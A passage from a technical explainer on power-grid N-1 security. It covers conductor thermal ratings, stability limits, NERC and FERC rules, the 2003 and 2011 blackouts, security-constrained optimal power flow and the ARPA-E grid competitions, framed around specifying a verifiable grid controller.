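| Convective cooling | 42.4 W/m | 288.6 W/m |
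| Radiative cooling | 39.1 W/m | 50.0 W/m |
| Solar heating | 22.4 W/m | 22.4 W/m |
| Heat the current may add | 59.1 W/m | 316.2 W/m |
| Rating | 793 A | 1,835 A |

The same wire can carry 2.3 times as much current on the cool, windy day, mostly because of the wind. If the two-area grid's 200 MW ratings were for the hot, still day, each line could carry about 460 MW on the cool, windy one. N-1 would allow imports of about 920 MW, more than area B's entire load, so complying with it would cost nothing that day unless something else limited the flow.

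A program can easily evaluate these equations, but someone has to supply the weather conditions and conductor parameters. IEEE notes that the standard does not recommend values of either for ratings.

### Static ratings and the assumed weather

A static rating uses one set of weather assumptions for a whole season or year. For normal summer conditions, PJM assumes 35 °C and no wind, which gives the Drake conductor a rating of about 840 A with the other values unchanged. The wind can't be weaker than zero, so this rating is risky only when the air is hotter than assumed.

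Other companies assume some wind. According to the New York Power Pool (1995), a 1982 revision raised the assumed wind from 2 to 3 feet per second and lowered the assumed air temperature from 40 to 35 °C. These changes in assumptions alone raise the rating of the Drake conductor by 14%, from about 1,030 to 1,170 A.

Western Power Distribution's *Improved Statistical Ratings for DNO Overhead Lines* describes the line ratings in Britain's local distribution networks as probabilistic, with a finite risk that a fully loaded conductor will exceed its design temperature. An N-1 test may therefore compare flows with limits that are themselves probabilistic.

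### Continuous and emergency ratings

PJM uses three ratings. A line can carry its normal rating indefinitely, its emergency rating for up to 24 hours and its "load dump" rating for 15 minutes. Despite the 24-hour allowance, operators try to bring the flow back below the normal rating within four hours.

The emergency rating is higher than the normal rating because it assumes a crosswind of 1.5 knots, or about 0.8 m/s, instead of still air. The time a wire takes to heat up does not account for the difference, because a conductor heats up quickly and, according to PJM's guide, all emergency ratings longer than 15 minutes are essentially the same. For the Drake conductor at 35 °C, the assumed wind raises the rating from about 840 to 1,130 A. Both calculations use the same maximum temperature, but the emergency rating carries more risk that the real wire will exceed it.

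PJM puts this risk at 1%, but its explanation refers to a wind of 1 knot while its list of parameters uses 1.5 knots. In the guide's records, the wind was 1 knot or less for about 2% of summer daytime hours and 5% of summer night hours. The records come from Pittsburgh and Washington between 1949 and 1964. Many of the instruments didn't register winds below 2 or 3 knots, so engineers divided the "calm" hours among 0, 1 and 2 knots on the advice of the weather service. The group that revised the guide in 2022 recommended newer data from a wider area.

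The guide also estimates what happens if the wind drops while a line is loaded to its emergency rating. One common 230 kV conductor would get about 30 °C hotter than its design temperature and sag about 2 feet further. PJM considers this acceptable because its members add about 3 feet to the required clearance. The emergency rating therefore depends on that extra clearance remaining.

The 15-minute rating relies on the time a wire takes to heat up, so it depends on how hot the wire is at the start. If a line in the two-area grid has been carrying 230 MW for ten minutes, it may not be able to carry 250 MW for another 15. A specification that allows 250 MW for 15 minutes must therefore track the line's recent loading or temperature as well as its present flow.

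### Who sets the ratings

In North America, the equipment's owner sets its rating. NERC's standard on facility ratings, FAC-008-5, requires owners of transmission lines to document their rating method. They can base it on manufacturers' ratings, an industry standard such as IEEE 738, or a practice they have verified by testing, experience or analysis. They must also explain how they considered ambient conditions, and cover normal and emergency ratings. But FAC-008-5 doesn't specify a wind speed or an acceptable risk, so two owners can comply with it and give identical lines different ratings.

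A line's rating also cannot exceed that of its most limiting component, which is often a switch, transformer or relay at one end. In that case, a cold wind may cool the wire without raising the line's rating.

In the European Union, each TSO sets the limits for its own grid, including any temporary overloads it allows. Neighbouring TSOs can therefore apply different limits to the same line, as E.ON Netz and RWE did in 2006.

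### Ratings that follow the weather

An ambient-adjusted rating changes with the forecast air temperature. Under the definition in FERC's *Managing Transmission Line Ratings*, it applies for no more than an hour, and the owner or operator must recalculate it at least hourly. It must also exclude solar heating at night. A dynamic rating can also account for wind, cloud cover or measurements of the line's sag and tension.

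In still air, the Drake conductor's daytime rating is about 1,000 A at 15 °C, 793 A at 40 °C and about 745 A at 45 °C. Loading the line to its 40 °C rating would therefore overload it at 45 °C. In the two-area grid, the same proportional drop between 40 °C and 45 °C would cut each line's limit from 200 to 188 MW and N-1 imports from 400 to about 376 MW.

PJM's planning ratings assume an air temperature of 35 °C from March to November and 10 °C from December to February. Its guide reports that temperatures stay at or below those values about 99% of the time in the longer season and over 88% of the time in winter. A rating adjusted for the actual temperature would therefore be lower than the planning rating for roughly 66 hours from March to November and up to 260 mild hours in winter.

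Leaving out solar heating at night raises the Drake conductor's rating by about 140 A in still air at 40 °C. T&D World objects that wind in line corridors often drops at night, so an engineer who assumes a wind speed of 0.6 m/s by day may need to assume as little as zero after dark. This objection applies to any rating that assumes wind both day and night, but not to PJM's normal ratings, which already assume still air.

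The calculated gains from including wind are much larger. *Leveraging the Existing German Transmission Grid with Dynamic Line Rating* (2023) finds that a line's capacity in cold air with a strong crosswind is four to five times its capacity at 40 °C with little wind. The study calculated these figures from weather data and heat equations rather than measuring them on working lines. It gives the whole line the rating of its worst section, since one sheltered valley can limit a line that is windy everywhere else.

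Wind is harder to forecast than temperature. Singh and colleagues find that, under average conditions, an extra 1 m/s of crosswind raises the Drake conductor's rating by 92 to 96 A, about as much as a six-degree drop in air temperature. The effect is larger at low wind speeds, where going from still air to 0.8 m/s adds about 290 A. A small forecast error on a nearly calm day can therefore cause a large error in the rating.

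This is a problem for N-1 because a wrong forecast can affect several lines at once. If the two-area grid's operator uses one wind forecast for all three lines and the wind drops, all three ratings will be too high. A verifier could use a cautious lower bound on the wind for the whole time T after a failure, but this would give up some of the extra capacity.

### Order 881 and FERC's work on dynamic ratings

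FERC Order 881, issued in December 2021, requires transmission providers to use ambient-adjusted ratings for service in the next ten days and seasonal ratings for service further ahead. They must also have emergency ratings, and operators of organised markets must be able to accept dynamic ratings from line owners who choose to use them. PJM's guide also requires the adjusted ratings to be in steps of 5 °F and to extend 10 °F beyond the local record high and low. Those steps make an adjusted rating easy to formalise as a table of temperatures and currents.

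The original compliance date was 12 July 2025, but FERC granted several extensions. California's grid operator asked for more time to coordinate the software with two market projects, and FERC agreed in April 2025 (FERC, 2025). RTO Insider's *FERC Approves Implementation Delay for ISO-NE Order 881 Compliance* reports a 17-month delay for New England. When FERC granted MISO an extension, a commissioner described the delays as industry-wide and beyond MISO's control.

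Burns & McDonnell's *Smart Budgeting Can Keep Utilities Ahead of FERC 881 Compliance Curve* gives the revised deadlines as April 2026 for New York, September 2026 for the Southwest Power Pool in the central states, and December 2026 for California and New England. MISO and PJM have until December 2028. The order doesn't apply to the Texas region, according to Texas RE's *Facility Ratings Documentation and Workbooks* (2025). So even in December 2026, a specification for an American grid controller can't assume the same kind of rating everywhere.

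Dynamic ratings remain voluntary. FERC's *Implementation of Dynamic Line Ratings* (2024), an advance notice issued before a formal proposal, considered requiring ratings to reflect the sun's position, forecastable cloud and, on some lines, wind. In June 2026, FERC's explainer still described the work as being at that stage. In July, Howland's *FERC eyes ‘grid-enhancing technology’ incentives* (2026) reported that the commission's chairman was considering incentives for a group of technologies that includes dynamic ratings.

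### August 2003: three lines below their ratings

On 14 August 2003, FirstEnergy, a utility in northern Ohio, lost three 345 kV lines in 36 minutes. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that each had touched a tree while loaded below its emergency rating:

| Time | Line | Load, as share of emergency rating |
|---|---|---|
| 15:05 | Harding–Chamberlin | 44% |
| 15:32 | Hanna–Juniper | 88% |
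| 15:41 | Star–South Canton | 93% |

Simulations showed that the system met N-1 until the first of these trips, but not after it. FirstEnergy's operators didn't know this because their alarm system had failed shortly after 14:14 and they didn't run a contingency analysis. MISO, which oversaw reliability in the region, had trouble with its state estimator for most of the afternoon. The first two trips were 26 minutes apart, so even a company meeting today's 30-minute requirement might not have run an assessment between them.

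Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. By about 15:46, only cutting off at least 1,500 MW of load around Cleveland and Akron might have prevented the blackout, but nobody did so. Lines in the 138 kV network began to fail, and at 16:06 the loss of another 345 kV line, Sammis–Star, started the rapid cascade.

FirstEnergy had calculated summer emergency ratings for many of its lines by assuming an air temperature of 32 °C and a wind speed of 1.9 m/s. That afternoon the air was 31 °C, but the wind in parts of the Akron area was between 0 and 0.6 m/s. Under FirstEnergy's assumptions, the Drake conductor is rated at about 1,440 A. In the actual weather, its rating would have been between 870 and 1,100 A, or 61% to 77% of that. A Drake line shown at 88% or 93% of its rating on the operator's screen would have been above its temperature limit.

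The Ohio lines may have had more thermal margin than this, because terminal equipment, not the wire, limited many of FirstEnergy's ratings. The Task Force blamed overgrown trees rather than excessive sag, although it accepted that sag may have contributed. The Harding–Chamberlin line supports this view, because at 44% of its rating it would have stayed within a safe temperature even in still air.

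A thermal rating limits how far a wire sags, but this prevents contact only if the space underneath is clear. At Harding–Chamberlin, investigators measured the wire at 46 feet 7 inches above the ground and the remains of the felled tree at 42 feet, with some of the tree missing. An N-1 proof that compared flows with ratings would have been correct at 15:00, but the line failed five minutes later. The three line failures were also not independent, because the same poor tree-trimming had left all three lines exposed to contact with trees.

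At the time, NERC had no requirements for tree clearance or for determining line ratings, though it now has standards for both. FirstEnergy inspected its lines from the air twice a year, and its notes from spring 2003 listed fewer problems than in the previous two years. The Task Force concluded that flights alone don't reliably show how far a tree is from a line, so a world model that relied on those notes would have contained the same error.

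## Set stability limits from offline studies

A thermal rating applies to one piece of equipment. But a grid can fail even when every line is within its rating, because generators fall out of step or voltages collapse. Engineers guard against this with stability limits, which usually cap the total flow across a group of lines, called a path or corridor.

Generators on the same grid normally turn in step. Power flows from area A to area B because A's generators run at a slightly advanced angle, and the flow is proportional to the sine of the angle difference. The flow peaks at 90 degrees and falls if the angle widens further. A short circuit near A stops much of the power from leaving for a fraction of a second. The turbines keep driving A's generators, which speed up and widen the angle. If relays clear the fault quickly, the remaining lines pull the generators back into step. If the corridor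 was heavily loaded or the relays were slow, the angle can widen too far for the lines to pull them back.

Voltage collapse has a different cause, a shortage of reactive power. Lines absorb more reactive power as their current rises. When one line fails, the others carry more current, so B needs more reactive power to hold up its voltage. If local generators can't supply it, the voltage falls, the lines must carry still more current to deliver the same power, and the shortage gets worse.

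### How a study finds the limit

Engineers usually calculate these limits days to months ahead, in roughly the following steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with a level of demand, a set of running generators and a list of lines out for maintenance.
2. Choose the faults to simulate in each scenario.
3. Raise the transfer in steps until a simulation fails, for example because generators lose step or voltages don't recover.
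4. Take the lowest failing transfer and subtract a margin for modelling errors and changing conditions.
5. Give operators the result as a number, a table or an equation.

Suppose the three lines in the two-area grid are very long, with a reactance of 240 ohms each. Area A holds its end at 230 kV. Local generators in B can supply up to 200 megavars (the unit of reactive power) beyond what customers there use. For a grid this simple, a formula can replace the search for the point of voltage collapse. Ignoring the lines' resistance, the most that B can import is

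Pₘₐₓ = (E² / 2X) × √(1 + 4QX / E²)

where E is the voltage at A, X is the combined reactance of the lines in service, and Q is the most reactive power that B's generators can spare. With three lines in service, X is 80 ohms and B can import about 491 MW. With two, X is 120 ohms and the figure drops to 370 MW. Imports must therefore be below 370 MW before the failure, although the thermal ratings would allow 400 MW.

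The limit also depends on which generators are running in B. The table uses an illustrative margin of 5%.

| Spare reactive power in B | Collapse after losing one line | Limit given to operators |
|---|---|---|
| 200 megavars | 370 MW | 351 MW |
| 150 megavars | 339 MW | 321 MW |
| 100 megavars | 304 MW | 289 MW |

A cap of 351 MW costs nearly $2,000 an hour more than the thermal limit of 400 MW, and the margin accounts for about $740 of that. It would be hard to replace the calculation with a watchful operator, because in the first row the voltage in B is still about 225 kV, or 98% of normal, at the point of collapse.

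Operators who receive only the 351 MW limit have no protection if the assumptions behind it change. Suppose a generator in B shuts down for maintenance and the spare reactive power falls to 100 megavars. Imports of 351 MW still comply with the published limit, but losing one line would now cause voltage collapse. Operators with the whole table would cut imports to 289 MW, but even the table covers only the conditions anticipated in the study.

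### What NERC requires

NERC defines system operating limits (SOLs) as all the equipment ratings, voltage limits and stability limits that operators use to assess the grid before and after a contingency. An interconnection reliability operating limit (IROL) is an SOL whose violation could cause instability, uncontrolled separation or cascading outages that harm the reliability of the wider grid. Each IROL has a time Tv, at most 30 minutes, which is the longest that operators may exceed the limit before the risk to the wider grid becomes unacceptable. Tv usually starts before anything has failed, because exceeding the limit only means that the next failure could cause one of these outcomes.

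*SOLs and SOL Exceedances* (2023), by ReliabilityFirst, a regional body that works with NERC, explains that the FAC standards cover how companies set and communicate limits, while the TOP and IRO standards cover how operators stay within them. FERC approved FAC-011-4, FAC-014-3 and the current definition of an SOL in March 2022, and all three took effect on 1 April 2024.

FAC-011-4, NERC's *System Operating Limits Methodology for the Operations Horizon*, requires each reliability coordinator to have a written method for setting limits. For stability limits, the method must include criteria for steady voltages, voltage recovery after a fault, generator angles and the damping of power swings. It must state any margins, describe how the limits allow for demand, generation and outages, and specify how much detail the study models need. The coordinator can't justify a higher limit by counting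 on automatic load shedding triggered by low frequency or low voltage.

NERC standardises what the method must contain but not the numbers, so a coordinator could choose a margin of 2%, 10% or none. FAC-011-4 also lets each coordinator decide how to identify IROLs and set their Tv, up to the 30-minute maximum. It permits real-time stability calculations in place of limits from earlier studies.

FAC-014-3 covers establishing and communicating the limits, and requires planners to pass on contingencies that may matter for stability. NERC's *ERO Enterprise Joint IROL Activity Report* (2024) describes the corresponding operating duties. Under TOP-001-6, transmission operators must not exceed an IROL for longer than its Tv. IRO-009-2 requires the coordinator to have a plan for each IROL it identifies at least a day ahead. The plan can include cutting off customers. If the grid exceeds an IROL,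 the coordinator must act, or direct others to act, so that the violation ends within Tv.

One coordinator asked NERC's reviewers why it should cut off customers in extreme cold to meet a 30-minute deadline if generators already ramping up would fix the problem in 35 minutes. The reviewers recommended considering more flexible rules for unforeseen conditions where no IROL exists. But under the present rule, a controller required to meet Tv strictly would disconnect the customers.

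### When a limit becomes an IROL

For the 2024 report, staff from NERC and its regional bodies interviewed 16 of the 17 reliability coordinators in North America. Together the 16 had about 99 IROLs, but five had none and one had 44. Thermal problems were a basis for 46 of the limits, stability for 27 and voltage for 15, with some overlap.

Differences in both grids and methods help explain this. One coordinator treats every stability limit as an IROL, while another includes only voltage stability limits. Some classify a limit by how much load its violation would put at risk, with thresholds from 1,000 to 2,400 MW. When simulating a cascade, one assumes that a line trips at 100% of its 15-minute rating, while another assumes 140% of its emergency rating. When planning operations, one rarely studies more than single failures, while another studies five or more if needed.

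In the two-area grid, a voltage collapse would cut off at most 700 MW of load. A coordinator with a 1,000 MW threshold would probably treat the import limit as an ordinary SOL. Another coordinator in the survey considers a cascade that puts 300 MW of load at risk unacceptable, and could make the same limit an IROL with a deadline of 30 minutes or less.

Almost all the coordinators also told NERC that the standards discourage them from declaring IROLs, because an IROL triggers further duties in areas such as cybersecurity and tree-trimming. Some use other names, including "SOL Plus" and "serious SOL", and the reviewers suspected that this was partly to avoid the extra duties. If a specification enforced Tv only for declared IROLs, the limits it covered would therefore depend partly on administrative burden. An AI controller would be safer if it applied the stricter rule to every limit whose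 violation could cause a collapse, whatever the limit is called.

### Limit advice in Australia

In eastern and southern Australia, the companies that own the transmission lines calculate the stability limits and send them to AEMO as "limit advice". AEMO converts the advice into constraints that its dispatch program must satisfy when choosing which generators run.

AEMO must follow the stability limits that the line owner has signed off, though it can use a more cautious limit if the owner advises one. Before using a less cautious limit, AEMO must carry out "due diligence", and both parties must sign off. AEMO checks that the revised limit is reasonable and that the grid would stay within its limits after the credible contingency named in the advice. The guidelines call this "a check only" and specify that AEMO does not recalculate the limit.

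This division makes sense because the owner knows its equipment best, and the second signature can catch some mistakes. But if the owner's study omitted a dangerous scenario, checking the contingency named in the advice may not reveal the omission. A verifier that used AEMO's constraints would start even later, after engineers had reduced the simulations to a formula.

### The Southwest blackout of 8 September 2011

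On a hot afternoon in September 2011, a single 500 kV line disconnected: Hassayampa–North Gila, which runs from Arizona towards San Diego. Within eleven minutes, about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, southern California and Mexico lost power. The line had tripped several times before, most recently in July, without causing a cascade.

San Diego imported power through two main corridors, this line from the east and a group of five 230 kV lines from the north called Path 44. According to FERC and NERC (2012), both were well below their SOLs just before the failure:

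| Corridor | Flow before the failure | Published limit | Share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassayampa–North Gila | 1,372 MW | 1,800 MW | 76% |
| Path 44 | 1,302 MW | 2,200 MW | 59% |

When the line tripped, about 12% of its flow moved to the 92 kV network of the Imperial Irrigation District, a smaller utility between the two corridors. Two transformers at Coachella Valley overloaded, and their relays disconnected them in less than 40 seconds. The relays were set at 127% of the normal rating, not far above the emergency rating of 110%, so operators had no time to respond. More equipment then went out of service, including generation that an automatic scheme disconnected to protect a transformer loaded to only 38% of its rating.

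San Diego then drew more power through Path 44, which overloaded it. The overload activated another automatic scheme, at the San Onofre nuclear plant, which cut all five lines at once. San Diego and the neighbouring part of Mexico blacked out. In the inquiry's simulations, the blackout happened only if the San Onofre scheme operated. The utility that owned the scheme had classified it as a "safety net" and believed it didn't have to study the scheme's effect on the grid.

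FERC and NERC concluded that both limits were invalid for the state of the grid at the time, and that the loss of the 500 kV line should have been associated with an IROL with a Tv of essentially zero, because the cascade began within seconds. Yet the region's reliability coordinator had recognised no IROLs that day. It operated on the assumption that companies would run the grid only in conditions they had studied, and that IROLs could not arise in those conditions.

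The studies left out several conditions present that afternoon. Some companies had studied only the heavy-summer case, which assumed that most generators would be available. On 8 September, demand was still high but seasonal maintenance had begun, so San Diego was importing more of its power. The seasonal studies also split the West into four regions, and nobody ran a full contingency analysis across all of them, although the failed line and the Coachella Valley transformers were in different regions. Most companies also left the transformers out of their studies because one side operated below 100 kV.

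The Coachella Valley transformers also had twice the impedance in the planning model that they had in the coordinator's real-time model, which changed their calculated loading by about 16%. The coordinator's next-day study had used inaccurate forecasts of power trading. When the coordinator reran the study with the actual figures, it found that losing the 500 kV line would overload the transformers enough to trip them.

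After the blackout, the inquiry also simulated the San Onofre scheme operating by mistake with no other failure. It found that if San Diego's load exceeded 3,500 MW, as it had for 851 hours in 2010, voltage would probably collapse, which could black out the city.

### Calculating limits in real time

Recalculating a limit from the grid's present state would avoid some of these errors, such as assuming that a generator is running when it is shut down for maintenance. In the 2024 review, several coordinators monitored voltage stability with programs that generally run every five to ten minutes. Several also simulated generator stability in real time. Others relied on limits stored in control-room displays, operating guides or spreadsheets.

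Coordinators told NERC that existing tools needed too much manual input and took too long for many real-time decisions. Some were also concerned about how to validate the limits the tools produced. Online studies often use simpler models than offline ones, so an online study can have the correct generators running but omit the relay that starts the cascade.

A machine learning model trained on many past simulations could speed up the calculation by predicting the limit. Its largest overestimate matters more than its average error. In the first row of the two-area table, the margin is about 18 MW. A model that is usually within 2 MW of the true collapse point, but once overstates it by 25 MW, could let the controller choose an import level that leads to collapse. A proof would need to bound the overestimate for every condition in which the controller relied on the prediction.

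### What a proof would cover

If a verifier takes the published number as given, it can prove that the controller always keeps the flow at or below that number. To conclude that the grid would survive a fault, it also needs the claim that the offline study was meant to support:

∀ s ∈ D, ∀ c ∈ C : P(s) ≤ P̄(s) ⇒ the grid remains stable after c

P(s) is the flow in situation s, P̄(s) is the published limit, and D is the set of situations where that limit is supposed to be valid. On 8 September 2011, a verifier could have correctly proved that both flows into San Diego were within their limits just before the cascade, but the claim connecting those limits to stability was false.

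A study tests this claim only at selected points. In the two-area grid, operators can safely interpolate between rows of the table because the true limit lies slightly above a straight line between them. With 125 megavars available, interpolation gives a collapse point of 321.5 MW, while the formula gives about 322 MW. But in a real grid, the limit can drop suddenly when a small change in flow activates a relay or an automatic scheme, so two safe test points don't prove that every point between them is safe.

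The Western rule of operating only in studied conditions could still be useful if engineers wrote out D. For the two-area grid, D might require three lines in service, at least 100 megavars of spare reactive power and specified relay settings. The controller would have to check these conditions as well as the flow, and begin reducing imports if any of them stopped holding. The studies would also have to cover the time this reduction takes, because a line could fail before imports reached a safe level.

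## Decide what may be done after a failure

How much the two-area grid may import depends on what the operator may do after a failure, as well as on the list of failures and the set of limits. If line ratings are the only limits, the grid may import 400 MW when the operator can't act after a line fails, and 500 MW when the operator can move generation from A to B before the 15-minute rating runs out. Engineers build the choice of allowed actions into the optimisation that sets the dispatch, meaning how much each generator produces.

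### One optimisation, two rules

Optimal power flow finds the cheapest dispatch that keeps flows and voltages within limits. *Recent Developments in Security-Constrained AC Optimal Power Flow* (Aravena, Molzahn and colleagues, 2022) credits J. L. Carpentier of Électricité de France with formulating it in 1962. After the 1965 blackout, T. Dy-Liacco proposed adding constraints for failures, and the resulting problem is called security-constrained optimal power flow (SCOPF). Carpentier later estimated that a single three-hour blackout had cost France at least as much as 50 years of savings from economic dispatch.

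Karangelos and Wehenkel (2019), in *An iterative AC-SCOPF approach managing the contingency and corrective control failure uncertainties*, set out the full problem. In simplified notation, it is to choose settings u₀, and settings u_c for every failure c on the list C, so as to minimise the cost of u₀ subject to:

1. F(0, u₀) ≤ L
2. F(c, u₀) ≤ Lₛ for every c in C
3. F(c, u_c) ≤ L for every c in C
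4. |u_c − u₀| ≤ Δ for every c in C

F(c, u) is the set of flows and voltages that the model predicts after failure c with the controls set to u, and F(0, u) is the same set with nothing lost. L contains the permanent limits, and Lₛ contains the looser short-term ones. Δ is how far the controls can move in the time available, which for a generator depends mainly on its ramp rate. The first constraint applies to the intact grid, the second applies to the minutes just after a failure, and the third applies once the operator has responded. A list of 9,000 failures produces 9,000 copies of each of the last three constraints.

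The preventive form sets Δ to zero, so a single dispatch must meet the permanent limits after every failure. In *Optimal Load Flow with Steady-State Security*, Alsac and Stott (1974) showed how to find such a dispatch. The corrective form lets the controls move after a failure. In *Security-constrained optimal power flow with post-contingency corrective rescheduling*, Monticelli, Pereira and Granville (1987) solved this version by letting generators change their output. They describe the result as having the "same security level" as the usual dispatch at a lower operating cost.

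The two forms are different specifications, and the same grid in the same condition can satisfy one and violate the other. The last column of the table leaves out the second constraint, as the classical corrective form did.

| Imports | Flow per surviving line just after a failure | Preventive | Corrective, with a 250 MW short-term limit | Corrective, no short-term limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 MW | 200 MW | Pass | Pass | Pass |
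| 500 MW | 250 MW | Fail | Pass if 100 MW can move in 15 minutes | Pass if 100 MW can move |
| 600 MW | 300 MW | Fail | Fail | Pass if 200 MW can move |

Importing 500 MW instead of 400 saves $4,000 an hour, but area B's plant must be able to increase its output from 200 to 300 MW within 15 minutes of a failure, or about 6.7 MW a minute, while generators in A reduce theirs by the same amount. If the plant takes three minutes to respond and then adds only 5 MW a minute, it can deliver 60 MW in time, and the highest compliant import is 460 MW. Checking compliance therefore requires data on how quickly power stations can change their output, which the preventive test does not use.

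Neither form requires the grid to be ready for another failure afterwards. With two lines carrying a total of 400 MW, the corrected grid is still in the alert state. ACER calls the step that returns a grid from the alert state to the normal state a "restoring remedial action". Here, the operator would have to cut imports by a further 200 MW to regain preventive security. A specification with only the four constraints would omit this step.

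### The minutes before the action works

The classical corrective form assumes that the grid settles into a stable condition after the failure and stays there until the operator acts. Capitanescu and Wehenkel (2007), in *Improving the Statement of the Corrective Security-Constrained Optimal Power-Flow Problem*, tested this assumption on a model with 60 buses and 23 generators. They found the cheapest dispatch under the classical form, then simulated the failure of a major branch without the corrective action.

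In a heavily loaded case, the planned correction moved 302 MW between generators, and the calculated result met every limit. But the power-flow calculation had no solution for the period after the failure and before the correction, which points to voltage collapse. Restoring a solution would have required cutting off at least 49 MW of load. In a second case, limited by line ratings, the flows on several branches rose to between 124% and 158% of their limits. The correction would have removed these overloads, provided no relay disconnected a branch first.

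Capitanescu and Wehenkel therefore added the second constraint. In the voltage case, the cheapest dispatch was then the same as the preventive one. They conclude that operators should handle a failure preventively if the grid would have no stable condition just after it. This result depends on modelling customers as drawing constant power, though real demand often falls when voltage does.

Whoever sets the short-term limit also decides how much the grid relies on a quick response. If the short-term limit equals the permanent limit, the corrective form is as strict and expensive as the preventive one. Raising the short-term limit lowers the cost. In the two-area grid, each extra megawatt of short-term rating per line allows 2 MW more imports, worth $80 an hour.

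### Solving it for a large grid

Writing out every constraint and solving them all at once works only on small grids. Wehenkel reports that a test grid with 73 buses and 111 contingencies produced a problem with 180,000 variables, which took 20 minutes to solve on a two-core computer. For the Belgian or French grid, including all double failures would mean about a million contingencies and a billion decision variables.

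Most failures don't affect the optimal dispatch, because a dispatch that survives the worst ones usually survives the others too. Capitanescu and Wehenkel (2008), in *A New Iterative Approach to the Corrective Security-Constrained Optimal Power Flow Problem*, therefore optimise against a few failures at first. They simulate the rest at the resulting dispatch and check whether corrective action could fix any violations. A filter then selects which remaining failures to add before the next round. Filtering saves time without weakening the rule if the rounds continue until the dispatch passes for every failure on the list, but the dispatch may be insecure if time runs out first.

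Decomposition splits the problem into one dispatch problem and a separate check for each failure. Suppose B's plant can add 100 MW in time. The dispatch problem is first solved without considering failures, and the solution imports 600 MW. If a line is lost, the surviving lines would carry 500 MW even after the 100 MW correction, which exceeds their permanent limit of 400 MW. The check for that failure therefore adds the constraint that imports may not exceed 500 MW. Solving the dispatch problem again with this constraint gives a solution that passes. *Mathematical decomposition techniques for power system expansion planning*, the final report on the 1987 method, calls such constraints feasibility cuts. In a real grid, each cut would involve the output of many generators.

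Cuts are reliable when the equations are linear, but Aravena and colleagues note that the method is no longer guaranteed to converge with the full AC equations. The AC problem can also have several local optima, so a solver may stop at a dispatch that is cheaper than its neighbours but not the cheapest overall. The DC model avoids both difficulties but can't check voltages.

Sometimes no dispatch satisfies the constraints. Capitanescu (2019), in *Approaches to Obtain Usable Solutions for Infeasible Security-Constrained Optimal Power Flow Problems*, lists heavy loading, unexpected renewable output and a lack of effective controls as causes. On the cold evening when area B has only 250 MW of working plant, it needs 450 MW of imports. That fails the preventive test, and it also fails the corrective test because the local plant is already at full output. The only compliant choice is to cut off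 50 MW of customers before anything has failed. A controller's specification needs a rule for whether the controller should do that or run the grid in breach of N-1 for the evening.

### The Grid Optimization Competition

The largest public test of SCOPF methods is a series of competitions run by ARPA-E, the US Department of Energy's agency for high-risk energy research. Challenge 1, launched in 2018, drew 27 teams. The grids had between 500 and 30,000 buses and thousands of contingencies, and the final event had 352 problems, 12 of them on real industrial grids. Each team's program had either 10 or 45 minutes on 144 processor cores to find the dispatch. It then had up to two seconds per contingency to calculate the state after the failure, so that the organisers could score the result.

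Aravena and colleagues, who include competition organisers and members of the top three teams, report that the winning team, gollnlp, found the best known solution in 58% of cases. In the other cases, its solutions were on average 0.15% worse than the best known with a 10-minute limit and 0.21% worse with a 45-minute limit. Only three approaches, including gollnlp's, produced a valid solution to every problem. The top three teams all used contingency screening and parallel computing. These gaps compare the programs with each other, so they don't show how far the best one was from the true optimum. Aravena and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring gave teams no reason to prove that a problem had no solution, or to bound how far an answer might be from the optimum.

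Challenge 1 used a preventive form, in which voltage regulators and generator governors responded automatically after a failure but nobody could make a new decision. However, the lines only had to stay within their emergency ratings, so the two-area grid could import 500 MW without any check that B's plant can ramp up in time. Calling a test "preventive" therefore doesn't fully specify it, because even a preventive test relies on someone acting later if it uses emergency ratings, which expire.

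Challenge 3 added decisions about when to start and stop generators and switch lines, over periods from a few hours to ten days. *GO Competition Challenge 3* (Holzer, Elbert and colleagues, 2024) describes a final event with 669 scenarios on grids of 73 to 23,643 buses. The score was the value of the electricity supplied, minus costs and penalties for violations.

| Solver | Total score ($ billion) | Scenarios with the best score | Final prize |
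|---|---|---|---|
| Best solution to each scenario, from any team | 1,124.4 | 667 | – |
| GOT-BSI-OPF | 1,120.3 | 47 | $360,000 |
| TIM-GO | 1,119.1 | 89 | $520,000 |
| YongOptimization | 1,103.1 | 331 | $550,000 |
| ARPA-E benchmark | 1,091.4 | 0 | Not eligible |

YongOptimization won about half the scenarios but came third on total score, presumably because it did worse on some very large grids. Two teams scored zero.

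Both challenges treated many limits as soft, so a program could break them and incur a penalty. Challenge 1's organisers argued that a control room needs some answer even when the solver fails, and that real equipment adjusts to small imbalances. In the best solutions to Challenge 3's real-time scenarios, penalties for power imbalances and overloaded lines were generally below 1% of the score. Penalties for overloads after the worst failure reached about 1% in a few cases, and those for reserve shortages were often between 1% and 10%.

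A penalty of 1% of the score is typically at least 10% of the fuel bill, because the score is mostly the value of the electricity supplied and generation typically costs no more than a tenth of the score. Holzer and colleagues call a solution "engineering feasible" only if it satisfies the physical laws and the engineering limits as well as the competition's hard constraints. A verifier would have to require all of these and also check more than Challenge 3 modelled. Challenge 3 calculated only real power after a failure, and used reserve requirements in place of checking voltage and modelling the loss of generators.

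Learned solvers were at a disadvantage in Challenge 1 because the final event included grids the teams had never seen. A real operator knows its own network and has forecasts of demand, so it could train a model on years of similar cases. In a follow-up to Challenge 2, the organisers removed the time limit and let teams use any hardware and method. By the time Aravena and colleagues wrote, teams had improved on 62 of 84 solutions, but only two by more than 1%, so the time limit doesn't seem to have held the solvers back much.

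### What market operators solve

Real-time electricity markets typically clear every 5 to 15 minutes, and most operators meet that deadline with linear approximations. The approximations also produce prices, which the nonconvex AC problem doesn't do directly. The New York Power Pool was using linearised equations for near-real-time dispatch in 1981. Operators represent stability and voltage problems with substitute limits on flows, such as those engineers derive from offline studies.

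Holzer and colleagues confirm that planning from minutes to days ahead still typically leaves out AC modelling. Operators instead run certain generators for voltage support, use cautious flow limits, and rely on automatic controls to correct voltages in real time. If those controls run out of range, voltages can go outside their limits and failures can cascade across the grid, even though the dispatch met every constraint in the market software.

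Several American market operators also plan dispatch over a series of intervals. They limit how fast generators can ramp from one interval to the next and test each planned dispatch against line failures. But a line that fails in one interval's test is assumed to be back in service in the next, so the plans don't account for outages that last longer than one interval.

Aravena and colleagues regard the preventive form as an accurate description of how operators run grids today. The exceptions are mostly specific schemes that engineers have studied in advance. Decisions coordinated after a failure are much more common in research papers than in practice.

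### Curative actions and grid boosters

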